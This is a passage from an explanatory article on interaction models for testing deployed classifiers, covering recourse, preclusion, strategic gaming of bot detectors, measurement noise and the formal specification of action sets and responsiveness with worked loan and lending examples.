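# Interaction models: specifying how inputs change when testing deployed classifiers

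## Why test a classifier against changes in its inputs?

An interaction model specifies which changes to an input are possible from a given starting point and what further changes follow from them. Researchers use interaction models to test classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a few categories, such as "approve" or "deny" for a loan application, or "human" or "bot" for a social media account. Each input is a row of features that record facts such as the applicant's age, income or number of dependents. The values of these features change while a classifier is in use. People pay off debts and grow older, the operators of bot accounts try to make them look human, and a laboratory reports a slightly different value for the same patient a month later. With an interaction model, a tester can apply such changes to an input and see whether the classifier's output changes.

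Separate groups of researchers have studied these changes under names such as algorithmic recourse (whether a person can change an unfavourable prediction), strategic classification (whether people will adapt to the rule) and robustness. In *Responsiveness Verification*, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025) proposed a common framework that keeps the classifier fixed and varies only the description of the changes between applications.

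### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers train a classifier on examples with known outcomes, such as past loans that customers did or did not repay. They set some examples aside at random and, after training, measure how often the classifier gets these right, which is its held-out accuracy. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this check as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the same source. The guarantee is useful, but it concerns an average over many different people, each seen once, and doesn't cover repeated assessments of the same person. Training fits what Cheon and colleagues call a "pointwise" mapping. An accurate classifier should give the right output for each input, but nobody has checked that its output changes correctly when the input changes.

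Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, constructed a small example with 150 loan applicants and two yes-or-no features.

| Has applied before | Aged 60 or over | Did not repay | Repaid | Most accurate output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10 | 25 | approve |
| no | yes | 11 | 25 | approve |
| yes | no | 12 | 25 | approve |
| yes | yes | 27 | 15 | deny |

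The outputs in the last column are right for 102 of the 150 people, or 68%, and no other rule based on these two features is more accurate. But the 42 people in the bottom row can't undo an earlier application or become younger, so nothing they do will change "deny" to "approve", and 15 of them repaid. A rule that approved everybody would leave no one with a denial they couldn't change, and it would be right 60% of the time. A developer who chooses by accuracy will pick the first rule, and won't see from the accuracy figure that 42 people have no way to get approved.

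Models with nearly the same held-out scores can respond differently when their inputs change. D'Amour and colleagues took a model that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients up to 48 hours ahead, using the records of 703,782 people, and trained 15 versions of it. The versions differed only in the type of one network component and in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Their held-out scores were nearly the same. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different versions. In two versions that differed only in their seed, the changes moved different numbers of risk scores across the alarm threshold, mostly for different patients or at different times. Some response to the time of day is defensible, since kidney function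 varies over the day, but a response that depends on the seed is much harder to defend, and the held-out scores did not reveal it.

### Three sources of change

Some changes come from ordinary life. Suppose a bank turns down a loan applicant in March, and she pays down her credit card and applies again in September. Her debt has fallen because of what she did, but her age and the length of her account history have also increased by six months simply because time passed.

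Other changes are strategic. The operator of a bot account who wants it labeled "human" can make it post more often, which may also raise the number of links it has shared, but the account is still a bot. Changing features to get a better prediction without changing the quality the classifier is meant to predict is called gaming. The feature values alone do not always show whether a change is gaming. For example, a loan applicant might pay off her credit card with money borrowed from her brother, which she will return once the loan comes through. The bank's records would show the same entry if she had saved for six months to pay it off.

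Noise can also change a recorded value without anyone doing anything. *What's in a number* (Gounden and Moodley, 2025) divides the noise in laboratory tests into biological variation and analytical variation. Biological variation is the movement of a substance in the body around its usual level. Analytical variation is the imprecision of the measurement, which can give two different results for one sample on one instrument. A single laboratory result therefore represents a range of possible values.

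The effect near a threshold can be large. Sampson, Elwell-Sutton and colleagues (2018), in *Discordance in glycemic categories and regression to normality at baseline*, screened 10,000 people in the east of England for a diabetes prevention trial and repeated the raised blood tests a median of 40 days later. Of 251 people whose first fasting glucose was in the diabetes range, 153 (61.0%) were still in that range at the second test. For HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar over a longer period, the figure was 311 of 394 (78.9%). Not all of this change is noise, since staff told participants that their first result was high and some may have changed their diet. Still, a classifier that takes one glucose reading as a feature could give many of these people a different output on a different day. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* argues that,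 in general, a confidence interval around a model's overall performance does not fully express the uncertainty of one patient's output.

### Too much response and too little

A prediction can go wrong in two ways when its inputs change. It may change too easily, so that a bot's operator escapes detection with a few extra posts, or a patient's risk category flips between two blood tests. It may also be fixed, meaning that no allowed action can change it. When a fixed prediction shuts a person out of a loan, a job or another good, the harm is called preclusion.

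Preclusion has occurred even in closely examined systems. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) analysed Pennsylvania's sentencing risk score, a simple points system with 37 features. The analysis let every part of a defendant's criminal history vary and held only age and gender fixed. It found two groups, defined by age and gender alone, whose members could never score as low-risk. Cheon and colleagues summarise the finding as the score predicting that every male defendant under 21 will reoffend, whatever his record. Nobody had noticed this, although experts could read the whole formula and third parties had audited it periodically. Cheon and colleagues then trained their own classifier on data about 29,400 people from New York State. Among those it predicted to reoffend, 17.3% had a prediction that stayed the same even when the test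 erased their criminal history. The test deliberately allows more change than anyone could make in reality, so a prediction that survives it does not depend on the person's record.

The same amount of response to input changes can be good in one application and bad in another. Cheon and colleagues measure this amount as responsiveness, the probability that an input drawn from the interaction model receives the target output, which is the output the test looks for. Suppose a loan applicant has been denied and the target is "approve". A responsiveness of 20% means she has a fair number of ways to get approved, and the bank may be content. For a bot account with "human" as the target, the same 20% means that a randomly chosen permitted change has a one in five chance of defeating the detector. Kothari and colleagues accordingly hold that predictions in content moderation should be fixed, while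 those in lending and hiring should respond at least somewhat to what people do.

The same statistic can thus measure harm in one setting and security in another. Lawless and colleagues found fixed predictions for 22.2% of the people in one credit data set, 7.4% in a second, and 55.3% of the accounts in a Twitter data set. A lender should worry about the 22.2%, while a platform might want the 55.3% to be higher, at least for accounts that really are bots. Both cases have exceptions, since lenders also face applicants who game their features, and a person mislabelled as a bot needs a way to change the prediction as much as any borrower does.

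### Why a fixed distance does not suit these features

Testing classifiers against changed inputs is an old practice in image recognition, and the usual method there needs no interaction model. The tester allows any change at all, provided that it is small. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the standard form:

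$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ its true category, $f$ the classifier and $\ell$ a measure of error. The tester looks for the changed input $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that causes the greatest error. This makes sense for images because the features are all of the same kind, the brightness or colour of a pixel, and a person would not see a small enough change.

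The features of a loan application differ in their units and in how they can change. Suppose the applicant is a woman of 40 with two dependants and $9,000 of debt, and the test allows any change up to a distance of 2 in these units. The test will include versions of her aged 38 or with one and a half dependants, which cannot occur. It will leave out the version in which she has paid off $3,000, the change she is most likely to make. Rescaling the features so that one year counts as much as $2,000 brings the repayment within the limit, at a distance of 1.5. But the test still includes the woman aged 38, because a distance treats increases and decreases alike, and age can only increase. A distance also can't require features to change together, whereas one of the constraints that Kothari and colleagues list requires a longer account history to come with a matching increase in age.

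Kireev and colleagues also point out that "imperceptible" has no clear meaning for some inputs, using the example of a fraud detector that sees the amount of a transaction and the device that sent it. There is no sensible way to decide whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible. A fraudster would not care, and would happily move from $200 to $2,000 if the detector let it through. Kireev and colleagues propose limiting changes by what they cost the attacker. This works well for fraud, but less well for inputs such as age or number of dependants, where some changes are impossible however much the attacker spends.

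### One person's change and a shift in the population

The changes described so far each affect a single input. A population can also change without any individual changing, as when a bank opens branches in a university town and its applicants become younger on average. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish between tests for these two kinds of change. In a shifted evaluation, the tester draws a new data set from altered conditions and measures average performance on it. In a contrastive evaluation, the tester modifies a single example and compares the outputs before and after. Tests with an interaction model are contrastive. Average performance can stay the same even when results for individuals change. For example, if a change of laboratory equipment wrongly moves a hundred patients into the high-risk group and corrects the classification of a hundred others, accuracy stays the same.

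Deployment can shift the population. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank estimates a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Developers usually respond by retraining on the new data, which may shift the data again, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out conditions under which this cycle stabilizes. Strategic behaviour is a special case of their framework. An interaction model is narrower because it describes only changes in features. It can describe the family in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) who buy books after learning that a model of student success counts the books in the house, but not the borrower whose interest rate rises while her features stay the same.

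### Training for change and testing for it

Much of the research has tried to train classifiers that respond correctly from the start. Cheon and colleagues see several obstacles to this. The training data seldom contain the right answer for a changed input. For example, nobody knows whether the applicant with $9,000 of debt would have repaid if she had owed $6,000. The training algorithm must also enforce the limits on change while adjusting the classifier, which it can do only for limits with a convenient mathematical form. Developers therefore tend to simplify the description of change or throw out every feature that people can alter.

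Testing a finished classifier is a smaller job. The tester generates changed inputs, submits them and counts the outputs. This requires only black-box access, which means the tester can query the classifier with any input but need not see its inner workings. Rules that tie features together, or further changes that occur only by chance, make the inputs harder to generate but require no changes to the classifier. The tester can also generate the inputs once and use them on every candidate model.

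A bot-detection experiment by Cheon and colleagues illustrates how a simplified description of input changes can make a test misleading. They trained 901 detectors and counted a "bot" prediction as gameable if at least 5% of the allowed changes turned it into "human". They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one category above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The detector with the best validation score had an AUC of 0.763 on test data, but 60.0% of its bot predictions were gameable. Using only features that account holders cannot change eliminated gaming but lowered the AUC to 0.570. When the researchers screened the detectors with a simplified, smoothed-out version of the constraints, the one they selected had an AUC of 0.754 and appeared to have no gameable predictions, but under the full constraints 57.1% were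 gameable. Screening with the full constraints left 76 of the 901 detectors, and the best of these had an AUC of 0.727, with 9.9% of its bot predictions gameable.

The comparison somewhat favors the full description, because that description was used both for screening and for measuring the results. The case against training is also a matter of degree. Kireev and colleagues trained classifiers to withstand attackers with a financial budget, and D'Amour and colleagues report a preliminary result in which a kidney model trained without any time stamps did just as well on held-out data. If a classifier fails a test, the developer still has to drop a feature, pick another model or train again, and a pass is only as reliable as the list of changes tested.

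## What is an interaction model, and how is it written down?

An interaction model has two parts, an action set and a rule for downstream effects. An action is a direct change to one or more features of an input, such as paying off a debt. A downstream effect is any other change in the features. It can be fixed or random, and it can follow an action or occur without one. Cheon and colleagues write both parts mathematically so that a program can generate the changed inputs and people who disagree about which changes are possible can point to the line they dispute.

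The loan table from Kothari and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. Let $x_1 = 1$ if a person has applied before and $x_2 = 1$ if she is 60 or over, with each 0 otherwise. A 45-year-old who has applied before has the input (1, 0). The most accurate classifier denies only people with the input (1, 1).

### The definition

For an input $x$ with $d$ features, the interaction model is the pair $I(x) = (A(x), P_{x,\cdot})$. The action set $A(x)$ contains all the actions open to somebody who starts at $x$. An action $a$ belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

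$$a_j \in A_j(x) \;\text{ for every feature } j, \quad G(x,a) \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad H(x,a) = 0$$

Each action $a$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and $a_j$ is the amount it adds to feature $j$. When a person at (0, 0) applies for a loan and the bank records the application, her action is (1, 0). The set $A_j(x)$ contains the changes allowed in feature $j$ taken alone, so the first condition by itself would let an action combine any allowed changes in different features.

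$G$ and $H$ then rule out some of the combinations. $G$ contains the limits written as inequalities, and $H$ contains those written as equations. If an applicant has 5,000 dollars to pay down her credit card and her car loan, the two debts can fall by at most 5,000 dollars in total, so $-a_{\text{card}} - a_{\text{car}} - 5000 \le 0$. If the bank records everyone as either married or single, a wedding changes both features at once, so $a_{\text{married}} + a_{\text{single}} = 0$. All these limits can depend on $x$, because what a person can do depends on where she starts. Kothari and colleagues also assume that every action set includes the null action, a list of zeros that leaves the input unchanged.

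The other part of the pair, $P_{x,\cdot}$, supplies a probability distribution $P_{x,a}$ for each action $a$. A draw from this distribution is the downstream effect $\varepsilon$, again a list of $d$ numbers, and the changed input is the sum

$$x' = x + a + \varepsilon$$

The reachable set contains every $x'$ that can arise in this way. Without downstream effects, it consists of $x + a$ for each $a$ in the action set.

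Cheon and colleagues separate random effects, whose distribution depends only on $x$, from causal effects, which depend on the action or on other effects that have already occurred. They use both to test the score that ranks patients for donor livers in the UK. The action gives a cancer diagnosis to a simulated patient who had none. One version of the interaction model adds random variation in blood values such as sodium. Another adds the consequences of advanced disease. With probability 0.3, the patient develops kidney complications, which multiply her creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood) by a factor between 1.2 and 1.8. If her creatinine starts at 100, $\varepsilon_{\text{creatinine}}$ is 0 with probability 0.7 and otherwise lies between 20 and 80. In general, such a chain is written $\varepsilon_j \sim P_j(\cdot \mid x, a, \varepsilon_{\text{pa}(j)})$,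 where $\text{pa}(j)$ are the "parents" of feature $j$, the features whose downstream effects influence it. Here the kidney complication is the parent of creatinine.

### The kinds of limit

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, suggest that people who know the application first describe each limit in ordinary language, and that the tester then translate it into a formula. The same few kinds of limit recur in lending, sentencing and content moderation. In the table, $x_j + a_j$ is the value of feature $j$ after the action.

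| Kind of limit | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Immutability | The number of dependants does not change | $a_j = 0$ |
| One-way change | "Has applied before" can go from no to yes but not back | $a_j \ge 0$ |
| Whole numbers | The number of accounts is a whole number from 0 to 10 | $a_j \in \mathbb{Z}, \; 0 \le x_j + a_j \le 10$ |
| One-hot encoding | Housing is exactly one of "own", "rent" and "other" | $x_j + a_j \in \{0,1\}, \; \sum_j (x_j + a_j) = 1$ |
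| Ordinal encoding | The highest degree, with levels numbered $1, 2, \ldots$, can only rise | the one-hot limits and $\sum_k k \, a_k \ge 0$ |
| If-then rule | Without a savings account there is no savings balance | $0 \le x_{\text{bal}} + a_{\text{bal}} \le M (x_{\text{acct}} + a_{\text{acct}})$ |
| Linkage | Another year at an address adds a year of age | $a_{\text{age}} = a_{\text{address}}$ |

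The top three rows each concern one feature and belong in $A_j(x)$. The others tie features together, so they go into $G$ and $H$.

Designers can mark a feature as immutable either because it cannot change or because they have decided it should not. Sample code on the page for *reachml*, a Python library for building action sets, in PyPI (the public index of Python packages) locks age and marital status with the comment that they "cannot or should not change". People can marry, but the designer has decided that marriage should not count as a way to get a loan.

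One-hot encoding, a common way to turn a category into numbers, creates one yes-or-no feature for each possible value and sets exactly one of them to 1. An applicant who moves from renting to owning changes "rent" by −1 and "own" by +1, so the changes sum to zero. Without the zero-sum constraint, the test would include applicants who both own and rent their home, and applicants with no housing status.

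For ordered categories, Cheon and colleagues use a grid of permitted moves, in which the entry for row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if a person can get from level $i$ to level $j$. The same grid works for a thermometer encoding, where each feature records whether a quantity has passed a threshold. Their Twitter data use account-age thresholds of 180, 365, 730 and 1,825 days, so a 400-day-old account is encoded as [1, 1, 0, 0]. Because accounts only get older, it can stay as it is or move to [1, 1, 1, 0] or [1, 1, 1, 1]. Only five of the 16 combinations of these four yes-or-no features describe a possible age, so a test that treated the features as independent would mostly query the classifier about accounts that can't exist.

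In the if-then rule, $M$ is a number larger than any possible balance. If the applicant has an account, the right-hand side is $M$ and the balance is free. If she has none, the right-hand side is 0, and so is the balance. The direction of the inequality is easy to get wrong. Kothari and colleagues, and after them Lawless and colleagues, illustrate the rule with employment and weekly hours, where $M$ is 168, the number of hours in a week, and both tables have the two features the wrong way round:

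$$\text{employed} \le 168 \times \text{hours}$$

An unemployed person who works 40 hours a week satisfies this formula, since 0 is less than 6,720, but the formula should exclude that case. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* has the inequality in the correct direction. An error like this can be hard to catch from data. The *reachml* library can check that everyone in a data set satisfies the limits, which will expose a rule that is too strict. But a rule that is too loose can pass, because employed people with 40 hours and unemployed people with none satisfy both the wrong formula and the right one.

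A linkage can be written correctly in more than one way. In Cheon and colleagues' model of a German credit data set, applicants cannot change their age directly, but each extra year at an address adds a year of age. A tester can write this as an equation between two parts of the action, as in the table, or keep $a_{\text{age}}$ at 0 and treat the extra year of age as a downstream effect that occurs with certainty. Both give the same changed input $x'$. The table in Kothari and colleagues has a looser version, $a_{\text{address}} \le a_{\text{age}}$, which requires age to rise by at least as much as time at the address. Unlike the equation, this allows for people who grow older and move house, but on its own it also lets a 40-year-old woman become 55 after two more years at her address. A tester also needs to take care when several linkages affect one feature. The German model also links age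 to completing a year of employment, but somebody who spends the same year in one home and one job gets only one year older.

The sample code on PyPI combines several limits. One of its three people is 32 and married, had her last default five years ago, and has the second of three job types. The time since her last default can rise by at most one year, and her age rises with it. Her job type can change freely under a one-hot limit, and her marital status is locked. Two possible times and three possible job types give six reachable inputs. Without the one-hot limit there would be 16, ten of which would describe a person with no job type or with several.

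### Why the joint limits matter

Many recourse methods support only the simpler kinds of limit. *ElliCE* (2026), a method for finding changes that would reverse a denial, distinguishes features that cannot change from features that must stay within a range, and treats one-way change as a special case of a range. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) uses a compact template:

$$A(x) = \{\, \delta : \delta_j = 0 \text{ for } j \in \mathcal{I}, \;\; \ell \le x + \delta \le u, \;\; \lVert \delta \rVert_0 \le k \,\}$$

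Here $\delta$ is the action, $\mathcal{I}$ lists the immutable features, $\ell$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest permitted values, and $\lVert \delta \rVert_0$ counts how many features change. The template can also include one-hot limits. The cap $k$ keeps recommendations short, which suits advice, but it handles linked features poorly. If another year at an address also adds a year of age, the action changes two features, and a cap of one would forbid it.

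Kothari and colleagues measured what the simpler limits miss, using a credit data set from the scoring company FICO. Under their full set of limits, 22.2% of the people whom a logistic regression model had denied had a fixed prediction. When they enforced only one-way change and whole numbers, about 99% of people appeared to have a way to get approved. Nearly all of the fixed predictions in this data set were therefore detected only when the limits also tied features together. The result comes from one data set and one type of model, but the direction of the error is general, because leaving out a limit adds actions, and an added action can make a fixed prediction look changeable but can't make a changeable one look fixed.

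### Responsiveness, average and worst-case

In this notation, responsiveness, the probability of reaching a target output, is

$$\rho(x) = \Pr\big( f(x') \in \hat{Y}_x \big)$$

The classifier is $f$, and $\hat{Y}_x$ is the set of target outputs, which contains only "approve" for the loan applicant. The set has a subscript $x$ because the target can depend on the starting point. In the liver test, $f$ predicts how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and the target is any prediction shorter than the one she had before the cancer diagnosis. A low $\rho$ in this test is a warning that the score treats cancer as good for survival.

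The worst-case version replaces the probability with a yes-or-no question, whether any reachable input at all receives a target output:

$$\rho^{\max}(x) = \max_{x'} \; \mathbb{1}\big[ f(x') \in \hat{Y}_x \big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The name suits gaming, where one successful change is enough to defeat the classifier. For a borrower, the same number describes the best case, and $\rho^{\max} = 0$ means that her denial is a fixed prediction. When the reachable inputs are few and each has positive probability, $\rho$ is 0 exactly when $\rho^{\max}$ is 0. This can fail if a feature varies continuously. For example, a classifier that approved only one exact income would have $\rho = 0$ and $\rho^{\max} = 1$.

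Both features in the loan table are yes-or-no and can only change from 0 to 1, with no downstream effects. The four reachable sets, with every action equally likely, are as follows.

| Starting point | Reachable set | Outputs | $\rho$ | $\rho^{\max}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0), (1, 1) | approve, approve, approve, deny | 3/4 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 1) | approve, deny | 1/2 | 1 |
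| (1, 0) | (1, 0), (1, 1) | approve, deny | 1/2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | deny | 0 | 0 |

People in the top three rows are already approved, so their worst-case value is 1 before they do anything. Their average is the share of possible outcomes in which they keep the approval. Only the bottom row concerns a denial, and both of its measures are 0.

The averages also depend on whether "no change" (the null action) counts as an action. Kothari and colleagues include it, but in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon and colleagues leave it out because they want to know how often an actual change to a feature would succeed. Without it, the value for (0, 0) falls from 3/4 to 2/3, and the values for (0, 1) and (1, 0) fall from 1/2 to 0, since those people can only change to (1, 1). Including the null action can change the average a lot when there are few possible actions, but hardly matters when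 there are many.

### Three interaction models for one applicant

A 63-year-old woman who has applied before starts at (1, 1). Under the limits in the loan table, her responsiveness is 0, so a tester looking for preclusion would flag the classifier.

Now suppose she can hide the earlier application by applying under her maiden name. This is not in the original example, and it changes only the action set. Her action on $x_1$ can be 0 or −1, and her age stays fixed. The reachable set becomes (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the classifier approves (0, 1). Average responsiveness is 1/2, because one of her two options works, and the worst case is 1. A bank worried about gaming should look at the worst case, because an applicant who wants the loan will use whichever name gets her approved.

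Or suppose that she does nothing, but the bank's system has a 10% chance of misrecording her as under 60. The action set then contains only the null action, and all the change comes from the downstream effect, with $\varepsilon_2 = -1$ with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The misrecorded input is (1, 0), which the classifier approves, so responsiveness is 0.1. The worst case is again 1, but it is not very informative here, since almost any error is possible. The average is more useful because it means that a clerical error would get one in ten such applicants approved.

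For the same classifier and the same person, three interaction models have now given three different results. She can't change the denial under the first, can evade it whenever she likes under the second, and has it overturned by chance one time in ten under the third. Responsiveness depends on the interaction model as well as the classifier, so a figure reported without its interaction model is close to meaningless. The models can also be combined. If she hides the application with probability 1/2 and the system independently misrecords her age with probability 0.1, the denial stands only when neither happens. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so her responsiveness is 0.55.

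### What equal weighting measures

The action set lists the possible actions but not their probabilities, which are needed to compute an average. By default, Cheon and colleagues give every action equal probability, and they estimate the average from a random sample when there are too many actions to list. They weight actions equally because in a safety test nobody may know in advance which change will expose a fault, and a tester who gives little weight to changes that seem unlikely may miss it. Someone with good information can sample suspicious actions more often, but the method then reweights the results so that the answer is still the equal-weight average.

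Responsiveness is therefore a share of possible changes, not a forecast of what people will do. The person at (0, 0) has a responsiveness of 3/4. Suppose that in a given year 30% of people like her apply again and 5% turn 60, independently of each other. Only 1.5% would then end the year at (1, 1), and the other 98.5% would still qualify for approval. A bank that read the 3/4 as a prediction would expect to deny 25% of them instead of 1.5%.

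*Feature Responsiveness Scores* gives an example in which the gap matters to the applicant. A 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor has been denied. The classifier would approve her with two loans, deny her with one, and approve her with none. Two of the three possible reductions lead to approval, so the score for this feature is 2/3. But if she pays off her loans one at a time, she will be approved after the first, whereas a friend in the same position who pays off two at once will be denied. Adding a guarantor has a score of 1, because the only possible change to that feature leads to approval.

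The same example casts doubt on that paper's remark that a score computed from indisputable limits alone is an upper bound on the true score. If the applicant can afford to pay off only one loan this year, the only reachable input is the one with two loans, and her score rises from 2/3 to 1. The remark holds for the worst case, because removing actions can never create a new way to reach the target, but not for a share of reachable inputs, because a limit may remove mostly failures.

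The result of using equal weights also depends on how the developer records the features. Suppose a bank denies somebody who owes $9,000 and would approve her at $3,000 or less. If the bank records debt in whole thousands, she can reach ten values, from nine down to zero, and it approves four of them, or 40%. If it records debt in three bands (up to $3,000, up to $6,000 and above), the share is one in three, although neither she nor the bank's policy has changed.

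Upper limits also affect the average. In the Twitter model, the number of posts can rise to 35,000. For an account with 200 posts, about 97% of the possible increases add more than a thousand posts, while an operator hoping to escape notice might add fifty. If the detector's output changes only for small increases, those changes will barely affect the average. Equal weighting is still a reasonable default, because any other weighting needs evidence about behaviour that testers seldom have. But comparing classifiers under the same interaction model is safer than interpreting one classifier's average on its own. The definition also leaves out the effort or expense of making a change, which is central to work on strategic manipulation.

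### Meaningful features and a single step

Limits like those in the table make sense only if each feature stands for something. Nobody can state a one-way limit for the brightness of a single pixel in a photograph. Text is similar. When Cheon and colleagues test whether language models comply with harmful requests, an action is a named way of rewriting the prompt, such as adding misspellings or translating it into French, and the downstream effect is the randomness in the model's answer. The formula $x + a + \varepsilon$ is then a shorthand, because translating a sentence isn't literally addition.

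The tester also has to know exactly what a feature means. Suppose "has applied before" covers only the past 12 months. The feature then returns to 0 if a person waits, so the one-way limit is wrong, and the woman at (1, 1) can reach (0, 1) and get her loan. A finding of preclusion would therefore be false. Unlike hiding the earlier application, waiting gives the bank nothing to object to, but the tester can't distinguish the two cases by her reachable set or the values of 1/2 and 1, which are the same in both.

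The definition describes one step: a person starts at $x$, an action and its effects occur, and the test ends at $x'$. Consider somebody at (0, 1), who is over 60 and applying for the first time. The bank approves her and records the application, which moves her to (1, 1), where it will deny every later request. Her responsiveness is 1/2 because one of her two reachable inputs leads to a denial. This value doesn't show that the denial is permanent or that using the bank's service causes it. To see that, a tester has to run the analysis again from (1, 1).

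Repeated attempts also make an unlikely outcome more likely to occur at least once. If the 63-year-old applies five times and the system misrecords her age independently each time with probability 0.1, the chance of at least one approval is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. A tester can cover some longer periods by widening the action set, for instance by letting two years pass instead of one. A wider action set will not cover a bot operator who tries a change, sees that the account is still blocked and uses that result to choose the next change, because in this definition the action never depends on an earlier output.

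## How are routine changes specified?

An ordinary loan applicant pays off debts, changes jobs, gets older and applies again, without trying to trick anyone. To find out whether these changes could ever get her approved, a tester has to specify which ones are possible for her. Some limits on these changes apply to everyone, while others depend on how one feature affects another or on her circumstances.

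### Limits that hold for everybody

An inherent constraint is a limit on change that applies to everyone, such as the fact that age cannot decrease. Kothari and colleagues start with these constraints because a tester can identify them without interviewing applicants, using the data dictionary, the document that gives each feature's meaning and permitted values.

Their list for a German credit data set (1,000 applicants, 36 features) lets an applicant directly increase nine features. For example, she can stay longer at her address, find a guarantor, or open a savings account and put money in it. Her age rises as a consequence, and the other 26 features stay fixed.

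A test that uses only inherent constraints is better at proving that a prediction is fixed than at proving that a person can change it. Every real applicant faces further limits, and omitting one can make a fixed prediction look changeable but never the reverse. Kothari and colleagues therefore recommend using such a test to flag harmful classifiers, not to certify safe ones. They also suggest repeating the test with only the limits everyone accepts when people disagree about a limit. A prediction that is still fixed would remain fixed if the disputed limit were added.

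This reasoning holds only if every limit on the list is true, and some are disputable. The German list locks the amount and duration of the loan, although an applicant could ask for a smaller one. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (Budde, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) treats both features as changeable for simulated applicants modelled on the same data. Cheon and colleagues also lock home ownership, reasoning that a renter can't buy a home without taking out another loan. A lock that is too strict can produce a false finding of preclusion. Locking the loan amount makes sense if the question is whether the applicant can get this particular loan, but the tester should then state that the finding applies only to that loan.

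### Links between features

Many features change together as time passes. In FICO's HELOC (home equity line of credit) data set, three yes-or-no features record whether an applicant's last late payment was within the past one, three, or five years. An applicant can switch these features off only by waiting, so Kothari and colleagues link each one to the length of the applicant's account history. Switching off the one-year feature adds one year of history, and switching off the others adds three and five years. The rule is approximate, since someone whose last late payment was 11 months ago needs to wait only one more month, not a year.

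Links like these follow from the calendar, and a tester can treat them as inherent. Links between income and savings, however, rest on a theory of cause and effect. Budde and colleagues describe them with a structural causal model, a set of equations that gives each feature's value in terms of the features that influence it.

Suppose savings equal 20% of income plus a fixed amount $u$ that differs between people. A woman who earns \$30,000 and has \$10,000 saved has $u = 4{,}000$. If she raises her income to \$40,000, her savings become $0.2 \times 40{,}000 + 4{,}000 = 12{,}000$. Her action is the extra \$10,000 of income, and the downstream effect is the extra \$2,000 of savings. If she instead sells her car and brings her savings to \$15,000, she has set that feature directly. The equation for savings no longer applies, and her income does not change.

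Budde and colleagues argue that most methods for personalised advice don't separate what a person does from the effects of doing it. These methods may tell an applicant to raise both her income and her savings when raising her income alone would have been enough. Separating the two requires somebody to supply equations for how features influence one another. Budde and colleagues knew the equations for their simulated applicants. For a real data set, they adopted an assumed diagram of which feature influences which and trained a neural network to approximate the equations from the data. If the diagram is wrong, the downstream effects will be wrong too. Partly for this reason, Kothari and colleagues left out probabilistic effects. With such effects, a test could show only that a prediction is probably fixed, and it would have to allow for errors in the causal model.

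### Personal limits

A change may be possible in general but out of reach for one person. Somebody who looks after a sick parent may be unable to work more hours, whatever the data dictionary allows. Budde and colleagues distinguish hard personal limits, which are features that a person cannot change at all, from soft ones, which are features that she could change with more or less difficulty. A hard limit removes actions from her action set. A soft limit leaves the action set alone and raises the cost of some actions:

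$$\text{cost}_u(a) = \sum_{i} w_{u,i} \, c_i(a_i)$$

The sum is over the features that person $u$ can change, $c_i(a_i)$ measures the size of the change in feature $i$, and $w_{u,i}$ is larger for features she finds harder to change. An advice system searches for the action with the smallest sum among those that get her approved.

Budde and colleagues propose asking people about their limits before giving any advice. In the simplest version, a person sorts the features by whether she can change them. She can also rank the changeable ones by difficulty, or give each a score. Other researchers have mostly asked people to react to advice they have received, so the first suggestions may be impossible for them to follow.

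A ranking gives the order of the features but not the distances between them, so the system has to fill those in. Budde and colleagues use a formula that can be rearranged as

$$w_{u,i} = w^{\min} + (w^{\max} - w^{\min}) \left( \frac{s_{u,i} - 1}{s_u^{\max} - 1} \right)^{\alpha}$$

where $s_{u,i}$ is the rank of the feature, starting at 1 for the easiest, and $s_u^{\max}$ is the rank of the hardest. With four features and weights from 1 to 7, $\alpha = 1$ gives weights of 1, 3, 5 and 7, while $\alpha = 2$ gives about 1, 1.7, 3.7 and 7. The designer picks $\alpha$, and the choice can change the advice although the applicant's answers are the same.

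To test how hard limits affect advice, Budde and colleagues let each simulated applicant change only a random selection of the four changeable features (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration). They measured validity, the share of denied applicants who would be approved if they followed the advice, and plausibility, the share whose new profile is at least as likely as their old one under a statistical model of the data. They compared an exhaustive search over a grid of possible changes, which used the true equations and accepted only plausible profiles, with iCARMA, a trained neural network that favours plausible profiles but does not require them.

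| Features each person can change | Validity, search | Validity, iCARMA | Plausibility, iCARMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

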